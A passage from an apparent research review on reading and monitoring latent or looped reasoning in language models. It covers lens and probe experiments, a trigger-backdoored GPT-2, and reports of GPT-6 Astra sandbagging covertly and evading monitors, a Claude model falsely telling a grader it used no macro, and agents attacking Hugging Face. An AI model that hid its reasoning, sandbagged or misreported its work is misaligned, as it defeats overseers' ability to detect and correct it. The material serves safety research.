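| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The targeted edits changed about twice as many answers as removing the thoughts did, so a thought can affect the output even when the model doesn't need it. But the most effective edit changes the thought in a direction calculated to favour the correct answer. Someone can calculate that direction without understanding what the thought means, but only if they already have the correct answer, which isn't available when the model is in use.

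In Chang and colleagues' transplant test, written reasoning controlled the answer far more strongly than latent thoughts did. Transplanting written reasoning from one problem to another changed nearly all the answers, while transplanting latent thoughts changed only one in 40. Chang and colleagues still take the latent transplant as evidence that a reasoning plan can move between problems, because it shifted the output towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning.

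The edits also improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain was in Qwen3-8B with Coconut, which rose from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved in every case, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the gains are too small to show that the researchers understood the models' reasoning.

### Disabling one thought at a time

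*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests individual thoughts in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers set one thought to zero, let the model compute the rest as usual and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% or more of the answers in several models, and the effect was often largest for a middle thought. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

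They also traced how far the effect of each change spread. In written reasoning, changing one step mainly affected the next. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last one. A monitor could therefore decode six thoughts correctly and still give a wrong account of how they are connected, if it treated each thought as leading to the next.

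Different readouts can also give different estimates of when a model settles on an answer. The researchers took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different runs, and measured how much support each thought still gave to the less likely answer. One answer already dominated at the early thoughts when they scored both in the model's normal answer format. But when they inserted the same thoughts into a separate test prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last thought.

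If zeroing a latent thought changes the answer, this may only show that the model has broken down, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything it normally receives. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), which studied models that reason about images, replacing the latent thoughts with random noise barely affected accuracy, but near-zero values made one model repeat itself. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs for such models and, for each, found at least one uninformative replacement that left accuracy roughly the same.

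### Control models that show the same patterns

If latent reasoning produces a visible pattern, models without latent reasoning shouldn't show it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). One control went through Coconut's training but used learned filler tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it never fed a vector back into itself. Another was a Coconut model whose training stages the researchers had partly mixed up.

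As Coconut took more thoughts on ProsQA, it gave more probability to the concepts that led to the target, which Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search. The filler model showed the same pattern without any feedback, and the Coconut model with mixed-up training showed the reverse even though it had feedback. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training and can't be evidence that the thoughts carry out a search.

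The maths results were similar. Shen and colleagues had found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts and suggested that the model uses these thoughts as a scratchpad. But the filler model's tokens decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did, even though the filler model solved far fewer problems.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts (or the filler tokens) to see what the models lost.

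| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed-up training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut lost almost none of its ability on ProsQA, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found, but lost most of it on GSM8K. The model in the last row did better at maths without its thoughts, so they had been making its answers worse.

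A model might also use its thoughts when they are present and fall back on something else when they are missing. To test for this, the researchers ran a model on one problem and copied in vectors from its run on another. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts did nothing to restore the other problem's output. On GSM8K, copying any one thought had a small effect, and copying all of them had a large one. The researchers also amplified the few directions in the ProsQA thoughts that most affected the model's error, which changed answers only when the amplification was very strong.

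Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Their results show that decoding an intermediate result is weak evidence that the model uses it, unless a control model fails the same test. The solutions Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded may still have been used, since both studies found that latent thoughts matter on maths problems.

### A readable result that makes no difference

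In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task simple enough to follow in full. Given three numbers, the model has to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 at each step. For 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 5 (the remainder of 55) and the answer is 21.

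The logit lens found the intermediate result at all six latent thoughts, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. In our example, a monitor would read "5" six times in a row and might assume that the model was storing the number for later use.

To see which copies mattered, Liang and Pan changed the second number, which alters the intermediate result and usually the answer. Changing the 9 to a 7, for example, makes the intermediate result 43 and the answer 23. They then copied vectors from the original run into the changed run, one position at a time, and checked whether this restored the original answer.

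Copying the vector at the marker just before the first thought restored the answer every time. At the first thought it worked in about 80% of cases, and at the second in about 70% when copied into the earlier layers. It never worked at the later thoughts, because the model had already passed on the information it needed. The "5" read at the sixth thought correctly reflects a number the model computed, but changing it there does not affect the answer.

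A copy can fail this test and still be usable. In another experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading the thoughts and the markers around them, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. Restoring access to any one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts therefore work as backups, which the copying test couldn't show. The fifth and sixth did little in either test.

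The lens also missed the third number, which the answer depended on. That number never became readable in the latent thoughts because the model sent it almost directly from the question to the answer. A transcript of the decoded thoughts would omit it and include a number that had stopped mattering.

### Steering thoughts that a probe can read

In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 2-7B to reason either in writing or with five Coconut-style latent thoughts. Probes could read sentiment, political stance and truthfulness from the latent thoughts, with scores from 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

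They then pushed the vectors towards the opposite stance. In Llama 3.1-8B, this moved the vectors about equally far with written reasoning and with latent thoughts, but it changed the sentiment of the response in 46% of cases with written reasoning and 3% with latent thoughts. The effect on the probabilities of the response's first words, a more direct measure, was 27 to 70 times weaker with latent thoughts in Llama 3.1-8B and 9 to 14 times weaker in Llama 2-7B.

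Huang and Qi suggest that the effect gets lost when the model switches from latent thoughts to language. But they trained these models on ProsQA, where smaller Coconut models hardly use their latent thoughts, so a simpler explanation may be that the steering changed something the models had learned to ignore. Running the same test on models trained for maths would help separate the two explanations.

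### What the Jacobian lens shows in looped models

A lens can read a looped model's vectors during any loop, although the model has no separate latent thoughts to decode. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens to Ouro 2.6B with four loops and Huginn with 16.

A lens aimed at the model's final layer showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops because the lens's averaged effects did not carry across the boundary between loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop worked much better. On a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, then "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, in the second and later loops.

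Another riddle asked which currency that country used before 2002. In Ouro, traces of "euro" faded after the second loop while "Italy" became stronger, and the model correctly named the lira. Huginn answered "the Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in any of its loops. The missing step would explain the mistake, though a single example can't confirm this explanation.

Wang and Reid tested such readings by replacing unstated concepts, as they had done with Mamba.

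| Where they edited Ouro | Answer followed the new concept |
|---|---|
| Loop 2 only | 21% |
| Loop 3 only | 29% |
| Loop 4 only | 25% |
| Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

Editing all the remaining loops brought Ouro close to the 42% of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. An edit to loop 2 alone often took effect and then disappeared, because the later loops recomputed the original concept from the text. Removing one concept's direction from loop 2 left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing ten directions left only 6 correct. An overseer who removed only one direction would wrongly conclude that loop 2 doesn't matter.

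Huginn also recomputes answers that it appears to store. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from about the second loop to the last. But when the researchers, halfway through 16 loops, cut off the input that Huginn receives on every loop, the answer's median rank across a set of prompts dropped from 11th to 2,749th within one loop. The timing of a reading matters too. In BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project without causal tests, Huginn added 732 and 359 to get 1,091, but the leading candidate for the third digit was 0 until the 23rd of 32 loops, when it changed to 9.

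The lens finds content through its effect on the output, so it can also miss content that the model is holding but not using at that moment. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep lists of words in mind, the lens found an average of 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen. Qwen is much larger than the other two and is unlikely to have retained the fewest words, which suggests that the lens missed some of them.

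### DiffusionGemma as a test of readability

DiffusionGemma revises each block of text in up to 48 rounds, passing its draft and one vector per position from each round to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. The Google DeepMind team therefore needed a way to decide whether the vectors are readable.

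Each vector starts as a mixture of the vectors for every word in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. The team kept the weights above 3% and made the rest equal, which erased any information in them. Scores on coding, maths and science tests stayed the same.

They then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining words made sense. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these words matched or resembled a word in the final text no more than ten positions away. Most of what the model passes between rounds consists of guesses about its final text.

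This is better evidence than decoding alone, because the model had to work with only the part people can read. Without the restriction, the model could still use the discarded part in rare cases the benchmarks don't cover. A developer worried about this could run the restricted version all the time, with no apparent loss in performance.

Readable drafts don't fully explain how the model gets from one to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". The answer depended on the 3, but it was readable only in a draft that the final text had overwritten, so a monitor would have to save the drafts to see it.

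In tests, a monitor could infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its final text about as well as it could for Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in several blocks, and each finished block is ordinary text that the model reads before it starts the next.

### What small models can show about large ones

Most of the detailed causal evidence comes from models that have about a billion parameters or fewer, use six latent thoughts, and can do one task. The percentages from these studies are unlikely to apply to a large general model, since they vary a lot even among small ones. When the base model was Llama 3.2-1B instead of GPT-2 small, the share of Coconut's answers with a verifiable trace fell by up to 49 points, while CODI's share changed by at most 8 points. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, removing a thought changed fewer answers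 in stronger base models.

Small changes to the task also affect how much can be read. When Liang and Pan's problems required four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. When they changed the modulus from 50 to a prime number, accuracy fell and few intermediate results remained readable. They explain that multiplication modulo 50 often maps different numbers to the same result, so the model can discard some of its earlier inputs, whereas with a prime it has to keep track of nearly all of them.

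Training on written solutions probably makes latent thoughts easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. It is mildly reassuring that lenses can partly read Ouro and Huginn, which both learned to loop during pretraining. But Ouro was also trained to predict words at the end of every loop, and a developer could leave out that training.

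Arithmetic is also unusually easy to translate from latent thoughts. Each step has one correct result, which often fits in a single token, so researchers can tell when they have found it. An agent's plan for a week of work has no single correct result to check a translation against.

The negative results carry over to other models better than the success rates do. One clear case of a number that can be read from the latent thoughts but doesn't affect the answer is enough to show that, in a model of any size, reading a value doesn't prove the model uses it. A reassuring result has to be checked again for each new model, as the DiffusionGemma team recommends, and perhaps after each stage of training.

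## Detecting misbehaviour from text and from internal state

A lens shows what a vector seems to contain, but a monitor has to support a decision. It must flag sessions in which a model engaged in a specified kind of misbehaviour, such as copying a leaked answer or underperforming on purpose, and raise few enough false alarms that people keep acting on its warnings.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million sessions. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones catches 90 bad sessions and misses 10. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is real. A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more bad sessions. If the monitor flags half of the bad sessions and 0.01% of the harmless ones, investigators have only about 150 sessions to read, but 50 bad sessions are missed.

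A monitor's recall is the share of bad sessions it flags. Researchers also often report the AUROC, which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

When the behaviour is rare, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. One monitor might score 90% of the bad sessions above every harmless one and the rest at random. Another might score every bad session just below the top 5% of harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. In our example, the first can catch 90 bad sessions with no false alarms, while the second can't catch any without raising about 50,000 false alarms.

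### Written and latent reasoners compared

Latent reasoning removes the text that monitors usually read, but a developer can still train a monitor on the model's internal state. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much this change weakens detection.

They compared four versions of Llama 3.2-1B. One answers immediately, and one writes out its steps first. The other two, a CODI model and a SIM-CoT model, use latent thoughts. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI with an extra decoder that learns to turn each latent thought back into a written step. All four answered the same maths problems from GSM8K and everyday multiple-choice questions from ECQA.

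The monitor had to detect when the model relied on a hint. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and once without it. They counted a case as reliance only if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. For example, if the user suggested 60, the model relied on the hint if it answered 60 with the hint and 50 without it, but not if it answered 60 both times. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it couldn't compare the two answers.

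The hints were always correct. If they had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because the model would rarely have given that answer otherwise.

At first, the models used hints too differently for a fair comparison. A correct hint raised the maths accuracy of the model that answers immediately from 25.5% to 47.5%, but lowered CODI's from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on questions with and without hints, and saved copies of each as its reliance on hints grew, so that they could compare monitors at different levels of reliance. By the end of fine-tuning, CODI solved 94.5% of the maths problems with a hint and 54.4% without one.

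The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, judged the written reasoning without special training. Other language models were trained on labelled examples to classify either the monitored model's own text or a translation of its latent thoughts by the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. The monitor with the most access was a probe on the internal vectors at the answer tokens, which all four models have.

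The table gives average AUROCs, first on the task used to train the monitors and then on a second dataset of the same kind. (The paper reports the second figure and the change, from which the first follows to within rounding.)

| Model and what the monitor read | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92, then 0.89 | 0.68, then 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, internal vectors | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.81, then 0.76 |
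| CODI, answer text only | 0.81, then 0.81 | 0.78, then 0.64 |
| CODI, logit-lens translation | 0.89, then 0.83 | 0.77, then 0.63 |
| CODI, internal vectors | 0.90, then 0.87 | 0.91, then 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, internal vectors | 0.90, then 0.85 | 0.78, then 0.53 |
| No reasoning, internal vectors | 0.91, then 0.90 | 0.94, then 0.88 |

On maths problems, written reasoning was about as useful to a monitor as the internal vectors, and translations of CODI's thoughts were nearly as useful. On everyday questions, written reasoning helped much less. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this difference to the contradictions that hints cause between a model's calculations and its answer in maths. For example, a model may calculate 50 and then answer 60 because the user suggested it. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases.

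Everyday questions allow many plausible arguments for the same answer, so the model can write one that supports the hint. The reasoning never mentioned the model's answer in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 7% of other cases. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in all the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from a random question, so that it would not match the answer. This raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

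SIM-CoT's decoder, which learns to translate each thought, didn't help. On everyday questions it produced almost the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every thought. The most useful signal was at the answer, where the probe's decisions tended to concentrate, so a developer can't use it to stop a model before it answers. When monitors could use only the reasoning, a probe did better than translated text for the latent models on maths, but scores on everyday questions were generally lower.

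Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is written. The maths results support this well, since the probes scored 0.90 or 0.91 on all four models. The results on the second set of everyday questions do not, because the probes' scores fell by 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT, compared with about 0.05 on the models without latent thoughts. This weakness matters because monitors in real use often receive unfamiliar data.

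Correct hints also give the monitors a possible shortcut. A correct hint can only change an answer that would have been wrong. If a model follows nearly every hint, detecting reliance is almost the same as predicting which questions the model couldn't have solved alone. This may be how a monitor without access to CODI's reasoning reached 0.81 on maths. A probe that learned to recognise difficult questions could fail on a model that follows hints for another reason, such as to agree with the user.

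The experiment used one small model and one kind of hint, and the researchers had trained the model to rely on that hint. The written solutions were only a few steps long, so the results don't cover long plans, where Korbak and colleagues expect written reasoning to be most useful to a monitor.

### Probing a deliberately compromised model

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried to detect the more serious case of harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer. Nobody can read latent thoughts well enough to label them as harmful, so Ramjee trained GPT-2 small to respond to two trigger tokens in order to know when such reasoning was present.

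The training data were short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The first trigger called for immoral reasoning, and the second let that reasoning affect the answer. Training followed Coconut's method.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7% |
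| Second only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

A monitor that read only the answers could hardly distinguish the first two rows. Ramjee trained a probe for each of the six latent thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, which get different answers. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none, which get similar answers. The probe for the first thought was right 89.4% of the time, but accuracy fell at each later thought, to 58.3% at the sixth.

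Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful early on and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the first thoughts. But the probes may have detected the trigger instead of the reasoning. In both the training and the test comparison, only one side contains the first trigger. A trace of that token would be enough to separate the two sides, and it might well be strongest in the thought just after the prompt and fade afterwards. Training another model in which the first trigger has no effect would show how well a probe can do from the token alone.

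Even if the probe does detect harmful reasoning, 89.4% accuracy is too low for monitoring a rare behaviour. If its error rate were the same on both kinds of prompt, it would raise about 106,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

Neither Ramjee nor Ferreira and colleagues tested Mamba-style recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues probed Mamba's residual stream for correct answers, and Yarden and colleagues probed Mamba-2's state, but not for misbehaviour. None of these studies gives an error rate for a misbehaviour monitor that reads recurrent state. The hint experiment would be easy to repeat on a Mamba-style model, with one probe on the recurrent state and another on the residual stream.

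### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's architecture

In September 2026, the question of unwritten reasoning reached one of the most widely used families of models. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.)

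Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same statement.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It writes out reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read | OpenAI's own documents |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without figures or a method |
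| It runs some layers more than once per token | One anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| It solves multi-step questions without writing because it is looped | Subramani's inference from the model's answers |
| How many loops it runs, and whether they share a cache | Not known |

A factor of two allows a modest amount of looping. A model with as many layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice, or run a quarter of them five times and the rest once. The figure rules out the long chains that a shared cache can create if Pachocki counted the longest path between readable tokens, but not if he counted only the layers that one token passes through.

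### How well monitors work on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on tests described in the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. One version of the monitor reads only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third reads everything.

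The tests use a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. By this measure, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought at most reasoning lengths, and usually from the full record, but easier from its actions alone. A monitor with a high g-mean² can still be impractical. The first monitor in our example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, even though over 99% of its flags were false.

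OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra more often writes little or nothing before it acts, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers compared longer stretches of reasoning. Astra remained harder to monitor in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The change the researchers introduced had shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave seemed independent of that change.

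Some of the improvement in action monitoring is also less reassuring than it looks. In one test, the models were asked to leak confidential figures. Astra scored better than Sol because it hid the figures less skilfully, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them.

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

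The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend in its own tests, with 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. It also estimated how difficult a maths problem each model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Measured in minutes, the difficulty was 30.9 for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute could usually understand Astra's compressed reasoning, but found more unclear phrases in it than in that of earlier models.

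### When Astra tries to avoid detection

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave and checked whether monitors noticed. These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

| Astra's instructions | What the monitor read | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, with no mention of a monitor | Chain of thought | 100% |
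| Attack the decoy, with or without a mention of a monitor | Everything | 100% |
| Do badly on multiple-choice questions and evade detection | Chain of thought | Below 11% |
| Do badly on coding tasks and evade detection | Chain of thought | 0% |
| Do badly on coding tasks and evade detection | Everything (first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring) | 2.1% |

Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, and the monitor's recall on the decoy attack fell well below 100%, even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack, because the attacks themselves were incriminating.

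Sandbagging leaves no such evidence. A wrong answer looks the same whether it was deliberate or a mistake, so the monitor depends on the reasoning to tell which it was. Sol's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions was still visible in its chain of thought nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra was much less able to hide long reasoning. During a coding task, OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve in secret, which normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor with the full record detected this every time. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which is easier than noticing an unexpected plan. The result still fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, although a model could write the innocent parts of a plan in its visible notes and leave out only the incriminating part.

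False alarms also matter when interpreting the sabotage results. When Astra had to sabotage simulated OpenAI systems, a monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt, but OpenAI had designed that monitor for high recall with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system also has to rank alerts, because a company can't page its security team for every session that a highly sensitive monitor flags. Only the most urgent alerts page the team, and Astra's attempts sometimes didn't get the top rank.

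OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to weaker detection rather than better behaviour.

### Competing explanations for the decline

Looping is an obvious possible cause of the rise in controllability, because it allows more computation before each token. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't account for the rise. But it also finds that controllability rises with the ability to work without written reasoning. The extra depth from looping might improve that ability, so looping could contribute indirectly. Training otherwise identical models with and without loops would test this, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

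General progress could produce the same decline without any looping. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning, and that models are becoming better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. If general progress is the main cause, the problem should grow with each generation of models, including ordinary transformers.

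Reinforcement learning may also contribute, since Astra's controllability rose during it, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, for example by grading it. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Pachocki points out that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. Training that shapes these messages could also change the reasoning. Pretraining text may also now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, which a model could learn from.

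Part of the decline may come from the tests themselves. OpenAI found cases where the monitor's criteria for misbehaviour differed from the grader's, and contamination may have inflated Astra's score for unwritten maths. Neither problem explains the large rise in controllability that OpenAI and the UK institute both measured. The other explanations could all be true, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

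### Checking written reasoning against internal state

When a model writes less, its monitors depend more on its internal state. A probe can read that state, but someone must first choose a behaviour to detect and collect labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that requires neither step.

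A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. The first receives a vector from the residual stream and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that they must contain much of the information in the vector. The measure of success is

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)

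If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction explained is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out a substantial part of each vector.

This reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started the training with ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each vector. To check whether the wording of the finished descriptions hid a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. This reduced the fraction explained only slightly.

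The method can reveal a difference between what a model writes and what it represents. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The model never wrote that this line was meant to mislead a grader, but the method's descriptions presented it that way.

Sometimes the descriptions suggest a less sinister explanation. In another test, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that came to 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its computation confirmed this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

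To measure how often this happens, the team looked for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description for any of them showed such awareness. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The team estimated the false alarm rate from 50 ordinary coding sessions. They flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could easily be above 10%. Checking more tokens also makes a false alarm more likely. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 per response would flag about 5% of harmless responses.

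Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the team tested the readings by changing the conditions and checking whether the readings moved as expected. The readings fell or stayed the same when the test prompts became more realistic. They rose when the team pushed the model's internal vectors towards the idea of being tested, and fell when the team pushed the other way. This supports using the readings to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

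The method also missed cases in a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote about being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. The 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of nearby tokens often showed no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

The descriptions contain false statements too. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details like this, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading it, but can't check a claim about the model's intentions that way.

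Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An AI investigator with the autoencoder could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Success depended on which layer the autoencoder read. One fitted near the middle of the model described the motive, but others fitted two-thirds of the way through described only particular habits that followed from it.

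All of these experiments read the residual stream. Latent thoughts are the same kind of vector, so the method could in principle describe them. However, its initial training uses summaries of text, and a latent thought has no text of its own to summarise. Recurrent state would be even harder to describe, because one layer's state in Mamba-2 2.7B has 256 times as many numbers as the residual vector, and the second model would have to rebuild them from a description of a few hundred words.

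## Whether developers should limit or disclose unreadable state

Reports that GPT-6 Astra reuses some of its layers started a public argument about how much unreadable reasoning developers should allow. Some researchers want companies to avoid it. Others think limited layer reuse is harmless, or that written reasoning will stop being useful whatever companies do. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that companies keep secret, such as how deep their newest models are.

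### The case for holding back

People who want restraint argue that nothing can yet replace written reasoning as a safeguard. Their main example is the attack of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, led its investigation of the attack. Greenblatt wrote that a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined" the investigation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI has said that its monitor for written reasoning would probably have caught the agents, as Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. But the monitor wasn't running, so the incident is better evidence that written reasoning helps investigators than that it prevents attacks.

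The next premise is that competition will lead other companies to use more unreadable computation once a leading company has made it normal. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that several experts worry less about Astra itself than about this precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

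Companies have commercial reasons to go further. Kahn writes that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power, and that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy. The first claim goes beyond the evidence from Huginn, where looping saved parameters but not computation. Even so, a smaller model that performs like a larger one is attractive to a company serving millions of users.

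Greenblatt adds that a small step may make a large one easy. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum essay that quotes his objection, describes the number of loops as something a company could increase later. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to run the extra layers throughout training. A developer of a looped model can train mostly at a low loop count and raise it afterwards, as Geiping and colleagues did when they ran Huginn with 64 loops. Other designs don't allow this. Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, and the largest looped model in the essay, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

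Greenblatt therefore asked whether Astra would perform better at a much greater depth, perhaps after slight fine-tuning, and whether its ability to reason without writing was above the trend. He also asked whether its design would make depth unusually easy to scale up in a later training run. Later tests suggest that Astra's ability to reason without writing did jump, but the other two questions remain open.

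Hashim reports that some researchers conclude no company should ever trade monitorability for performance. Taken literally, that norm would also rule out better pretraining, which, according to Pachocki, makes models more capable even when they write no reasoning. A workable norm has to specify which changes it covers, and recurrence is the obvious candidate.

### Looping as extra layers

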